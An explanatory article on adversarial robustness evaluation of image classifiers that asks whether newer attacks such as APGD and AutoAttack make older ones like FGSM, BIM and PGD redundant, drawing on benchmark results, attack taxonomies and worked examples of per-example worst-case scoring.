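# Do Newer Adversarial Attacks Replace Older Ones in Robustness Evaluation?

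## What would it mean for a newer attack to replace an older one?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine learning model gives a wrong or forbidden output. In the usual illustration, an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes) correctly labels a photograph of a stop sign. Certain changes to the brightness of the pixels, too small for a driver to notice, may make the classifier label it a speed limit sign instead. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) list road signs among the reasons people study the subject, though they doubt that many real attackers would gain much from fooling a self-driving car. They also list malicious files that slip past a malware detector.

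An adversarial attack is a procedure that searches for changes to an input that make a model fail. Researchers have published many attacks, often as improvements on earlier ones, so anyone testing a model has to choose which to run. Running only the newest is safe if it makes the older ones unnecessary.

### What the attacker may do

With no limits, an attacker could paste a speed limit sign over the stop sign, which would prove nothing about the classifier. Evaluators therefore fix a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the threat model allows. For images, change is most commonly measured by the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single colour value. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker change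 every colour value in the image by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. Changes that small should not alter the label a human would give the image.

Threat models also differ in how much access the attacker has to the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's output. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on another model, the surrogate, and needs access to the target only to try the finished example. In a query attack, the attacker repeatedly sends altered inputs to the target and uses only its outputs to guide the search. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) divides query attacks into score-based attacks, which use the target's confidence scores, and decision-based attacks, which use only its final label.

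An old and a new attack can be meaningfully compared only under the same threat model. If one attack succeeds by changing pixels twice as much as the other, its success is not evidence that it searches better.

### Success rate and robust accuracy

The attack success rate is the share of tested inputs on which an attack makes the model fail. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of white-box attacks, records the smallest change with which the attack fooled the model on each image. It defines the success rate at budget ε as the share of images for which that change is no larger than ε. An image the model already misclassifies counts as a change of size zero, and therefore as a success. Other papers count only images that the model first classified correctly, so two published success rates can differ even when the attacks perform equally well.

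*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, defines robust accuracy as a property of the model, the share of inputs it classifies correctly under every change in the allowed set. Robust accuracy is usually well below ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on that leaderboard classifies 93.6% of untouched images correctly and 75.28% under attack at the 8/255 budget.

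The second figure is an upper bound, because nobody can check every allowed change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can move up or down by as many as 8 whole steps, the image has up to 17^3072 permitted versions, a number with 3,780 digits. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no efficient general method is known.

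An attack examines a tiny, well-chosen part of this space. If it finds an adversarial example, the matter is closed for that image. If it finds none, as Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, points out, the evaluator still does not know whether a different attack would have found one. Images on which the attack failed therefore include some that are truly safe and perhaps others that only look safe, and the measured robust accuracy can be equal to the true value or above it, never below. (Certification methods work from the other side and prove a lower bound, but it often lies far beneath the true value.)

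A model's reported robust accuracy can be far higher than its true robust accuracy. One defence on the RobustBench leaderboard had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, but a standard set of four attacks lowered the figure to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then reran one of the four, a query attack based on random search, on the same model with 30 starting points instead of one, and reached 7.40%. Even this is only an upper bound, and the true figure may be lower.

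### Scoring several attacks together

Suppose an evaluator runs a set A of attacks on n images. Let c(a, i) be 1 if the model still labels image i correctly after attack a, and 0 if attack a breaks it. The per-example worst case is then

R(A) = (1/n) × Σᵢ min { c(a, i) : a in A }

One way to combine attacks is to count an image as broken if any of them succeeds on it, then average over all images. Carlini and colleagues recommend this score, as do Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The tempting alternative is to compute robust accuracy separately for each attack and report the lowest.

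Averaging each attack's results over all images before taking the worst case can greatly overstate robustness. Goodfellow describes an extreme case with n images and n attacks, in which each attack breaks one image and no two attacks break the same one. Every attack then has a success rate of 1/n. With a thousand images, the lowest robust accuracy under any single attack is 99.9%, but accuracy is zero when each image is scored against the attack that breaks it.

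Now add an attack b to the set. For each image the minimum runs over one more outcome, and a minimum over more numbers cannot rise. So R(A with b) is less than or equal to R(A), whatever b is. The size of the drop has a simple meaning too:

R(A) − R(A with b) = the share of images that b breaks and no attack in A breaks

Removing attack b from a set raises the model's robustness score by exactly the share of inputs that only b breaks, so it can never make the model look less robust. If that share is zero, the score stays the same, and an old attack in this position has been superseded. Its own success rate doesn't matter, because a strong attack may break only inputs that others in the set also break, while a weak one may break some that all the others miss.

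The per-example worst-case score assumes an attacker who can try every attack on each example and keep whichever works. Goodfellow notes that some attackers can't do this, for instance because they have only moments to act or because the operator will close their account after a few suspicious inputs. The score is too pessimistic about robustness against these attackers. A white-box attacker can usually avoid such limits by testing attacks on a private copy of the model first.

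### Three meanings of "better"

In a hypothetical test, a model correctly classifies ten images before any attack. An older attack makes the model misclassify images 1 to 4. A newer one makes it misclassify images 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 to 10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old attack | broken | broken | broken | broken | holds | holds | hold | 60% |
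| New attack | broken | broken | broken | holds | broken | broken | hold | 50% |
| Both | broken | broken | broken | broken | broken | broken | hold | 40% |

The new attack has a higher average success rate than the old one, 50% against 40%, and a paper could fairly report it as an improvement. But an evaluator who runs only the new attack will put the model's robust accuracy at 50%, while running both attacks lowers it to 40%, because only the old attack succeeds on image 4.

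The two success rates could not have shown this because they don't measure whether the attacks break the same images. Suppose the older attack breaks four images out of ten and the newer one breaks five. If the newer attack breaks all four that the older one does, the older one adds nothing and robust accuracy is 50%. If the attacks have no broken images in common, together they break nine and robust accuracy is 10%.

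People who call a newer attack better may therefore be claiming any of three things:

- It has a higher success rate on average.
- On a given model, it breaks every input that the older attack breaks.
- It does so on every model and against every defence.

In the ten-image case, the new attack meets the standard of a higher average but not that of covering every input. Papers that introduce attacks mostly argue for a higher average, and the evidence for even that is often weak. Cinà and colleagues found that new attacks have been compared with old ones on different models, with different amounts of computation and with different code. The code alone can determine the outcome. In their tests, one attack scored 90.9% on a measure of effectiveness in its original version but about 26% in another library's version, which by default restarted the search five times and so reached its limit on model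 calls early. A new attack compared with the weaker version would have looked like a larger improvement than it was.

Covering every input on one model is a stronger property, but it does not save an evaluator any work, because confirming it on the model under test requires running the old attack there anyway. Results from a different model are not enough, because attacks rely on assumptions about the model, and a defence may break one attack's assumptions but not another's. Carlini and colleagues conclude that no attack is strongest everywhere. Retiring the older attack in general would be justified only if the new one covered it on every model and defence, which no finite number of tests can establish, though a single counterexample can refute it. Any argument for retiring it therefore has to rely on how the two attacks work, or on a long record across varied models.

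Cinà and colleagues come close to measuring these stricter properties. Their "local optimality" score reaches 100% only if, for every image on one model, an attack finds a change at least as small as the smallest found by any attack in their pool. "Global optimality" averages that score over several models, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, a larger photograph collection. No attack reached 100% globally. One scored 99.8% on ImageNet, but for one way of measuring change on CIFAR-10, the best attack scored 93.2%. Because these scores depend on the size of the change, an attack can score below 100% and still break every breakable image at a fixed budget such as 8/255. The scores also don't show whether the attacks that found smaller changes were older ones. Still, they are evidence against the idea that a single attack makes the rest redundant.

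At a fixed budget, the toy case has a real counterpart. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran four attacks, the set they named AutoAttack, on dozens of published defences. On one CIFAR-10 model the two most successful attacks left robust accuracies of 29.10% and 29.73%. All four together left 26.93%. The strongest single attack had thus missed 217 of the 10,000 test images that some other attack in the set could break. (The four are not successive versions of one attack, so this is evidence about overlap rather than about age.)

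That model is not typical. On 14 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, the best single attack and all four attacks combined gave robust accuracies less than 0.1 percentage points apart. This agrees with Carlini and colleagues, who remark that the two figures are often very close. The gap exceeded one point on four models, and the original papers had overstated the robustness of each by more than 20 points. Additional attacks mattered most on defences whose first evaluation was wrong, and an evaluator does not know in advance which those are.

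### Why evaluators drop attacks anyway

The most obvious reason is computing time. The attacks that Cinà and colleagues rank lowest on CIFAR-10 had run times from about 8 seconds to more than 2,300, so one poorly chosen attack can take longer than many others combined. Evaluators can save some of this time by running attacks in sequence and passing on only the images that no earlier attack has succeeded on, as AutoAttack does. In the ten-image case, the old attack would have only five images left to try if it ran second. The saving shrinks as models become more robust. If the first attack fails on three quarters of the images, the next one still has to try all of those.

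The other reason to drop older attacks is clutter. Mahmood and Rathbun describe nearly exponential growth in papers on adversarial machine learning since 2018, and nobody can run every attack. Long tables of results also mislead readers. Goodfellow gives an invented example in which a model errs on 3%, 11% and 99% of inputs under three attacks. A reader may conclude that the model resists two of the three, but the 99% error rate alone means that the defence has failed. Carlini and colleagues add that running several nearly identical attacks reveals little more than running one, and they prefer a short, varied list. These are good reasons to report fewer numbers and avoid duplicates, but they do not show that the older attack is the duplicate. An evaluator can also run ten attacks and still publish a single per-example figure.

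These savings come with a risk of overstating robustness. Croce and Hein tested 49 models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. However, they write that most defence papers had relied on one popular attack or weaker versions of it. The figures therefore show how much a narrow set of attacks can overstate robustness, not the effect of retiring an old attack from a good set, which may be much smaller.

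The two possible mistakes are still unequal. Keeping a useless attack wastes some computing time, which the evaluator can see because the attack breaks nothing new. Dropping a useful one leaves no trace in the results, but an attacker who still has it will find that it breaks image 4. Athalye and colleagues write that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

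## How do researchers sort attacks into lineages?

An attack lineage is a series of attacks in which each keeps the core idea of an earlier one and changes part of it. An evaluator who wants to run only the newest attack in each lineage first has to decide which attacks belong together. Researchers mostly call these groups "categories" or "families", and they don't all draw the same boundaries.

### Sorting by the part that changes

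Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, sorted 23 transfer attacks by the part of the procedure that each one changed. Most of them run the same loop on a surrogate classifier f. The loop starts from an image x with the true label y. At each step the attack computes the gradient of a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. It then moves every colour value by a small fixed amount η in whichever direction raises the loss:

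x₀ = x

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + η · sign(gᵢ), where gᵢ = ∇ₓ L(xᵢ, y, f)

The sign function keeps the direction of the gradient for each colour value and discards its size. If L is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, the attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Zhao and colleagues use as their baseline.

Attacks that use the loop fall into four categories, depending on which part they change: how the gradient accumulates across steps, which image goes into the surrogate, the loss, or the surrogate itself. A fifth category covers attacks that skip the loop and instead train a separate network to produce the perturbation.

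| Category | What the attack changes | Dated members |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient stabilisation | Combines gradients from several steps | MI (2018), PI (2021) |
| Input augmentation | Computes gradients on transformed versions of the image | DI (2019), Admix (2021) |
| Feature disruption | Pushes the surrogate's internal features away from those of the original image | TAP (2018), NAA (2022) |
| Surrogate refinement | Alters or retrains the surrogate so that its gradients carry over better | SGM (2020), DSM (2023) |
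| Generative modelling | Trains a network that outputs a perturbation in one pass | GAP (2018), BIA (2022) |

A category can contain separate attacks rather than successive versions of one. In input augmentation, for example, DI randomly resizes and pads the image, TI shifts it, SI scales its pixel values, VT adds random noise and Admix blends in a picture from another class. A later attack replaces the earlier transformation with a different one, so nothing in its design suggests that it will fool the model on the same images.

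Some evidence suggests that the categories correspond to a real difference in the images the attacks produce. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which attack had produced an adversarial image, and it named the right category 75.61% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. It did especially poorly on PI, which they attribute to PI's similarity to the related attacks MI and NI. But two attacks can produce similar-looking perturbations and still succeed on different images.

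### One lineage in formulas

MI, NI and PI form a chain. All three address the same weakness in the plain loop, which follows the surrogate's gradient one step at a time. The loop can get stuck at a local optimum, a perturbation that works better on the surrogate than any similar perturbation but has little effect on the target. This can happen because the two models may divide up the space of images very differently even when they are about equally accurate.

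MI adds momentum, a running total of earlier gradients:

MI: gᵢ = μ · gᵢ₋₁ + ∇ₓ L(xᵢ, y, f)

The number μ sets how much of the old total MI keeps at each step. Zhao and colleagues use μ = 1, which keeps all of it. Suppose the gradient for one colour value is 4 at the first step, 3 at the second and −1 at the third. The plain attack raises the value twice and then lowers it. MI's running totals are 4, 7 and 6, so it raises the value all three times. The running total is meant to stop a brief reversal in the gradient, which may be a quirk of the surrogate, from changing the attack's direction.

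MI still measures each new gradient at the current image, although momentum is about to carry the image further. NI first jumps ahead along the accumulated gradient, by a distance that α controls, and measures there:

NI: gᵢ = μ · gᵢ₋₁ + ∇ₓ L(xᵢ + α · gᵢ₋₁, y, f)

This is meant to get the attack out of poor local optima faster. PI keeps the momentum but jumps ahead along the most recent gradient only:

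PI: gᵢ = μ · gᵢ₋₁ + ∇ₓ L(xᵢ + α · ĝᵢ₋₁, y, f), where ĝᵢ₋₁ = ∇ₓ L(xᵢ₋₁, y, f)

PI was a correction to NI. NI uses the running total of past gradients to choose where to measure the next one, but PI's designers found that the last gradient alone was a better guide. If the running total is 7 and the last gradient was 3, NI measures its next gradient at a point 7α away and PI at a point 3α away.

NI and PI both reduce to MI when α = 0, and to the plain loop when μ = 0 as well. The newest formula still doesn't make the older ones unnecessary, because an evaluator who runs NI sets α above zero. After the first step, NI then computes its gradients at different points from MI and may finish at a different image. The algebra doesn't guarantee that this image will fool every target that MI's would have fooled.

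### Taking attacks apart

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) treats white-box attacks as combinations of interchangeable parts. It divides each attack into a "surface", which turns the model's outputs and gradients into directions for changing the input, and a "traveler", which moves the input in those directions.

The surface has three parts. The first is the loss, which can be cross-entropy, either of two losses that compare the score of the correct class with that of the highest-scoring wrong class, or no separate loss. The second is an optional saliency map, a rule for deciding which pixels matter most, which has two versions. The third is the norm, which can be L-infinity, L0 (how many values change) or L2 (the overall length of the change).

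The traveler also has three parts. The attack may or may not start from a randomly altered input. It may or may not use a change of variables, which rewrites the input so that no pixel can leave its valid range. Finally, it uses one of four optimisers, the rules that turn directions into steps. Eight well-known attacks come apart like this:

| Attack | Loss | Saliency map | Norm | Random start | Change of variables | Optimiser |
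|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA (2015) | None | JSMA's | L0 | No | No | Plain steps |
| BIM (2016) | Cross-entropy | None | L-infinity | No | No | Plain steps |
| DeepFool (2016) | None | DeepFool's | L2 | No | No | Plain steps |
| CW (2017) | CW's | None | L2 | No | Yes | Adam (adapts the step for each value) |
| PGD (2018) | Cross-entropy | None | L-infinity | Yes | No | Plain steps |
| FAB (2020) | None | DeepFool's | L2 | No | No | Steps back towards the original after a success |
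| APGD-CE (2020) | Cross-entropy | None | L-infinity | Yes | No | Momentum and adaptive step size |
| APGD-DLR (2020) | DLR | None | L-infinity | Yes | No | Momentum and adaptive step size |

On this reading, PGD is BIM with a random start, and FAB is DeepFool with a different optimiser. There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 possible combinations. Eight are the attacks in the table, and Sheatsley and colleagues built the other 568.

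To compare so many attacks they needed a common yardstick, and they named it the Pareto Ensemble Attack. For every budget, it takes the lowest accuracy that any of the 576 attacks achieves within that budget. Plotted against the budget, these values form a curve that lies on or below the curve of every individual attack. An attack's score is the area between its own curve and this one, so a smaller area is better. The budget can include computing time as well as the size of the perturbation:

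B = size of the perturbation + θ × computing time

With θ = 0, time is free, as in most evaluations. Sheatsley and colleagues tried values up to 2.

The Pareto Ensemble Attack and the per-example worst case both combine many attacks, but the Pareto Ensemble Attack is weaker because it uses one attack for all inputs at a given budget. In the earlier ten-image test, it would give 50% robust accuracy, while the per-example worst case gives 40%. The study therefore ranks attacks by average strength and can't show which attacks break inputs that the others miss.

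The experiments covered seven datasets: three of images (MNIST's handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST's clothing, and CIFAR-10), two of network traffic for intrusion detection, one of phishing websites, and one of malware. The threat models used the three norms, each with and without a penalty for computing time. Every attack ran for 1,000 steps in ten trials, on ordinary models and on models trained on adversarial examples to make them more robust (adversarial training).

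No attack lowered accuracy the most at every budget, and the well-known attacks weren't the best either. On MNIST, the best new combination under L2 brought accuracy below 1% with half the perturbation that CW needed. Under L-infinity, the gain was only 8% over APGD-DLR, the best of the known attacks there. BIM needed a slightly smaller perturbation than PGD and APGD-CE (0.28 against 0.29 on a normalised scale), although both came later and build on it. That difference is too small to mean much, but it is not evidence that the later attacks improved on BIM.

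The choice of measure also affected the results. DeepFool and FAB sharply reduced accuracy with tiny perturbations, but neither ever got it below 1%, so both counted as failures under the measure that required this.

Sheatsley and colleagues mainly found that the best attack depends on the setting. They compared attack rankings using a correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Under L-infinity, rankings carried over almost perfectly between MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and between the two network traffic datasets. Rankings on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to any other dataset under any norm. Rankings also carried over poorly between norms, especially between L0 and L-infinity.

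Adversarial training could greatly change how attacks ranked. In one comparison, on MNIST under L2 with computing time not counted, the ten best attacks on the ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one.

The same was true of the attacks' individual components. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, the older cross-entropy loss beat the newer DLR loss in 96% of comparisons, 45 percentage points more often than on ordinary models. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest this is partly because the training also used cross-entropy. On ordinary models, the change of variables, which CW introduced in 2017, lost all 86 statistically significant comparisons that involved it.

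These results give good reason to doubt that swapping one part of an attack improves it everywhere. They are weaker evidence about published attacks, because nearly all of the 576 exist only in this study and some are poor combinations that nobody would use. The fall to rank 445 may not help much in predicting how the rankings of the eight familiar attacks would change.

### AttackBench's categories

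Cinà and colleagues made a third scheme for the first version of AttackBench. Its main division is by goal. Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD look for the most damaging change no larger than ε, while minimum-norm attacks such as CW look for the smallest change that causes an error. The scheme also records the norms an attack supports and five choices about how it runs:

- the loss
- the starting point, which may be the original image, a random change to it, or an image the model already assigns to another class
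- the treatment of the gradient, for instance whether the attack rescales it before each step
- the optimiser
- the schedule by which the step size shrinks, if it does

Cinà and colleagues write most of the attacks as one general algorithm with these choices left open, and conclude that most are similar or almost identical.

Attacks with similar descriptions can still differ greatly. FGSM (2015), the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step and BIM repeats that step many times, but the two have the same entries because the number of steps isn't one of the categories. The two component schemes also describe some attacks differently. Sheatsley and colleagues treat the random start as the only difference between PGD and BIM, while Cinà and colleagues list PGD as starting from the unaltered image. For FAB, only Cinà and colleagues list a random start.

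### Attacks with several ancestors

Zhao and colleagues categorize each attack by the key contribution its original paper claimed. So how a paper presents its attack can determine which older attacks it appears to replace. NI and SI come from the same 2020 paper but belong to different categories because NI changes the gradient and SI changes the input.

Researchers disagree about how to classify VT, which adds noise to copies of the image and averages their gradients. Zhao and colleagues put it under input augmentation, with DI, while *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) lists it under optimisation techniques, with MI. An evaluator who treats VT as replacing the older attacks in its category would drop DI under the first scheme and MI under the second. Gu and colleagues also merge feature disruption and surrogate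 refinement into one category, "model component", so keeping one attack per category would leave out one of two quite different ideas.

Many attacks have more than one ancestor. GAPF (2021) trains a generator, as GAP did, but uses a loss on internal features, which comes from feature disruption. APGD-DLR combines PGD's loop with momentum and a loss much like CW's. Ancestry is therefore a graph, and a single line from oldest to newest leaves out some parents. If the attack suite (the fixed set that the evaluation runs) keeps only the newest attack in each lineage, APGD-DLR replaces PGD, and it also replaces CW if it is counted as a descendant of both.

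### What "latest" can mean

Publication dates don't always identify a single latest attack. DI and TI appeared at the same conference in 2019, and VT, Admix and PI all came out in 2021. The latest attack also changes as new ones are published. The newest surrogate refinement attack that Zhao and colleagues tested dates from 2023, but they cite another from 2025.

"Latest" may also mean the last attack in a citation chain, in which each paper presents its attack as an improvement on the one before. MI, NI and PI fit this definition well, but input augmentation attacks don't, because the paper that introduced TI never compared it directly with DI. A later paper may cite an older attack without showing that its own attack is better.

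Most evaluators probably treat the newest attack in their software library as the latest one available. Among the versions that Cinà and colleagues collected, σ-zero, an L0 attack from 2024, appeared only in its creators' own code and not in any of six common libraries, so anyone relying on those libraries would have taken an older attack for the newest. Attacks with the same name can also differ. The original code for APGD used cross-entropy, while the version in the AdvLib library used DLR by default, and Sheatsley and colleagues count those as two different attacks.

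## Do the newest white-box attacks contain the older ones?

The best-known attack lineage starts with FGSM, which takes a single step, and continues through BIM, PGD and APGD to AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence. FGSM, BIM, PGD and APGD all move the image in the direction of the gradient's sign, and FGSM is a special case of PGD. Newer attacks are therefore most likely to make older ones unnecessary in this lineage.

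### From one step to four attacks

An earlier attack used a slow general-purpose optimiser, L-BFGS, on every image. In 2015, FGSM replaced it with one calculation:

FGSM: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y, f))

At the 8/255 budget, this moves each colour value 8 steps up or down. The weakness is that the gradient describes the loss only close to the original image. Eight steps away, the direction that raises the loss may be different. BIM therefore takes smaller steps and measures the gradient again after each one:

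BIM: x₀ = x, xᵢ₊₁ = P(xᵢ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵢ, y, f)))

P is the projection, which moves any colour value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. If a value was 100 in the original image and the budget is 8, the projection turns 111 into 108.

BIM always starts from the original image, so running it again ends at the same local optimum. PGD uses BIM's update but starts from x₀ = x + ζ, where ζ is a random change within the budget, so each restart is a new search.

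Croce and Hein traced PGD's remaining failures to its fixed step size and its loss. In their tests, the loss levelled off after a few steps unless the step size was extremely small, and those tiny steps didn't give better results either. Their attack, APGD, starts with a step size of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also does so if the last check left the step size alone and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving it goes back to the highest-loss point it has found. The update itself adds some momentum:

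z = P(xᵢ + η · sign(gᵢ))

xᵢ₊₁ = P(xᵢ + 0.75 · (z − xᵢ) + 0.25 · (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁))

The problem with the loss appears when a model is very confident. The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of the class scores. The weight is p_y − 1 for the correct class, where p_y is its probability, and pᵢ for each wrong class i. Suppose the correct class leads every other by 200 points. The wrong classes then have probabilities of about e⁻²⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. All the weights become zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing every score by 100 would restore the gradient without changing any of the classifier's decisions. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Its gradient was zero for nearly every colour value, and PGD became far more effective once they rescaled the scores.

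They proposed a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, DLR is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives −200/400, which is also −0.5. DLR is positive only when the model misclassifies the input.

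Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, using three losses. The PGD column below shows the version that was most often the best, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Loss | Average robust accuracy, PGD | Average robust accuracy, APGD | Models on which APGD beat all six PGD versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
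| CW (2017) | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR (2020) | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

Most of the improvement comes from changing the loss. Switching PGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowers the average by 4.37 points, while switching from PGD to APGD lowers it by between 0.84 and 1.94. With PGD, the older CW loss does as well as DLR on average. On individual models, CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better, so the main reason to prefer DLR is that its worst shortfalls are smaller.

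AutoAttack addresses a different failure, the reliance on one kind of search. It combines one run of APGD on cross-entropy with nine runs of APGD on a targeted form of DLR, each aimed at a different wrong class. It also includes a targeted version of FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square, a query attack that doesn't use gradients. Croce and Hein left FGSM, BIM and plain PGD out of the suite, but they didn't rely only on the newest attacks in that lineage.

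### Can PGD miss what FGSM finds?

PGD with one step of size ε and no random start is FGSM. In practice, evaluators run PGD with many smaller steps, so it may never test the image FGSM would have produced.

Suppose only one colour value in an image matters. It starts at 100, and an attack can change it by at most 8. As the value increases, the loss rises until 103, falls until 106, then rises again, and the model makes a mistake at 107 and above. Because the loss is rising at 100, FGSM jumps to 108 and succeeds. PGD, starting at 100 with steps of 2, goes to 102 and then 104, where the loss is falling, so it returns to 102 and keeps alternating between those two values. A random start above 106 would lead PGD to the error, but a start at 105 would lead it back to 103.

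PGD can also find an adversarial example and then lose it. Cinà and colleagues note that many implementations return only the image from the last step, even if an earlier one was better. Keeping the image with the highest loss is an improvement, but it can still fail with cross-entropy. Suppose that at one step the correct class has a probability of 0.45 and a single wrong class has 0.55. The model is wrong, and the loss is 0.80. At a later step the correct class has 0.28 and nine wrong classes have 0.08 each. The loss is now higher, at 1.27, but the model is right. An attack that keeps the highest-loss image would discard the adversarial example it had found. This can't happen with the CW or DLR loss, since both are positive only for errors.

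Two conditions together would guarantee that a newer attack breaks every input an older one breaks:

- The newer attack tests the exact image that the older one would have returned.
- It counts the input as broken if the model gets any tested image within the budget wrong.

For FGSM, both take little compute to meet. The evaluator computes the FGSM image, tests it and keeps it if it fools the model, which adds about 1% to the compute needed for a 100-step attack.

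APGD nearly does this already. Its first step has size 2ε, and the projection cuts that back to ε. If APGD starts from the original image and uses the same loss as FGSM, the first image it reaches under L-infinity is exactly the FGSM image. If it starts from a random point, as Sheatsley and colleagues describe it, the first step still moves every colour value with a nonzero gradient to the edge of the budget. But the directions come from the gradient at the random point, so some may be opposite to FGSM's.

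FGSM is easy to contain only because it takes a single step. The same guarantee takes much more computation for PGD. To be sure of testing the image that an older PGD run would have returned, a newer attack would have to repeat that run with the same step size and random start, which amounts to running the old attack.

### What it means when one step beats many

PGD can in principle do everything FGSM can, so an evaluator should be suspicious if PGD does worse. Athalye and colleagues list this result among the signs of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. If the loss surface is full of small bumps, PGD's short steps follow them, while FGSM's one long step may pass over them.

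Croce and Hein's comparison fits this explanation. APGD did worse than some version of PGD mainly on models where the best step size was 2ε, which they attribute to gradient masking. A step of 2ε moves every colour value to the edge of the budget, wherever it starts, so PGD with that step size is close to a series of FGSM jumps.

A weak PGD result can have other causes, though. For example, forty steps of ε/100 can't move a colour value by more than 0.4ε, so PGD could do worse than FGSM even on a model with good gradients. The evaluator should check the settings and the code before attributing the result to the defence.

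Comparing the attacks image by image is a more sensitive test than comparing averages. PGD might break 60% of images and FGSM 30%, but if FGSM breaks even a few that PGD missed, PGD's search has failed on those images. This is a reason to keep running FGSM even when it never changes the final score.

### AttackBench's ranking

Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench to compare attacks under equal conditions. It covers 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, from six software libraries and the attacks' original code. The paper reports 815 experiments in total, but the counts it lists for each norm and dataset add up to 650.

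Each attack may use up to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes (which give the model's output) and backward passes (which give the gradient). That is enough for about 1,000 steps of a typical attack. Once an attack reaches the limit, AttackBench gives it correct predictions and zero gradients, so it can't make further progress. AttackBench then takes the best adversarial example from the whole run, even if the attack's own code would have returned a worse one. This removes the last-step problem from the comparison, so an evaluator who runs the same code without AttackBench may get weaker results.

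Attacks such as PGD need a budget set in advance, so AttackBench runs them at ten budgets per image to find the smallest that works. Under L-infinity, it starts at 1/255, doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success. Once it has a budget that fails and one that succeeds, it searches between them. PGD runs for about 100 steps at each budget.

The optimality score comes from a graph of robust accuracy against the budget. Let ρ be the model's accuracy on unaltered images, and let ε₀ be the budget at which all the attacks together bring accuracy to zero. Aᵢ is the area under the curve for attack i up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the curve for the best result on each image from any attack. Then

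local optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − Aᵢ) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

For example, if ρ is 0.9, ε₀ is 10, A* is 3 and Aᵢ is 4, the score is (9 − 4)/(9 − 3), or 83%. Averaging over the models for a dataset gives the global score. The table shows the three highest global scores for each norm, with the year of each attack's publication. (L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes, and APGDt is the targeted version of APGD.)

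| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero (2024) 98.4%, FMN (2021) 85.3%, VFGA (2020) 80.2% | σ-zero (2024) 99.8%, FMN (2021) 87.5%, VFGA (2020) 71.2% |
| L1 | PDPGD (2021) 93.2%, APGD-L1 (2021) 90.9%, FMN (2021) 90.4% | APGD-L1 (2021) 98.0%, PDPGD (2021) 97.3%, APGDt (2020) 94.8% |
| L2 | DDN (2019) 92.9%, APGD (2020) 92.9%, APGDt (2020) 92.2% | DDN (2019) 98.6%, APGDt (2020) 98.1%, BIM (2016) 97.3% |
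| L-infinity | APGDt (2020) 97.6%, APGD (2020) 97.5%, BIM (2016) 94.6% | APGDt (2020) 99.2%, PDPGD (2021) 98.2%, FMN (2021) 98.2% |

Under L0, the newest attack performs best by a wide margin. Under L2, an attack from 2019 outperforms several from 2020 and 2021, and under L-infinity, the 2020 attacks outperform those from 2021. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) identify σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the attacks that consistently do best. An evaluator who picked the most recent attack for each norm would have missed two of these four.

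Cinà and colleagues give results for individual models in the extended version of the paper. Under L-infinity, the original APGD code scored higher than every version of FGSM, BIM and PGD on all five CIFAR-10 models. This is the best evidence in AttackBench that a newer attack can replace the older attacks it builds on.

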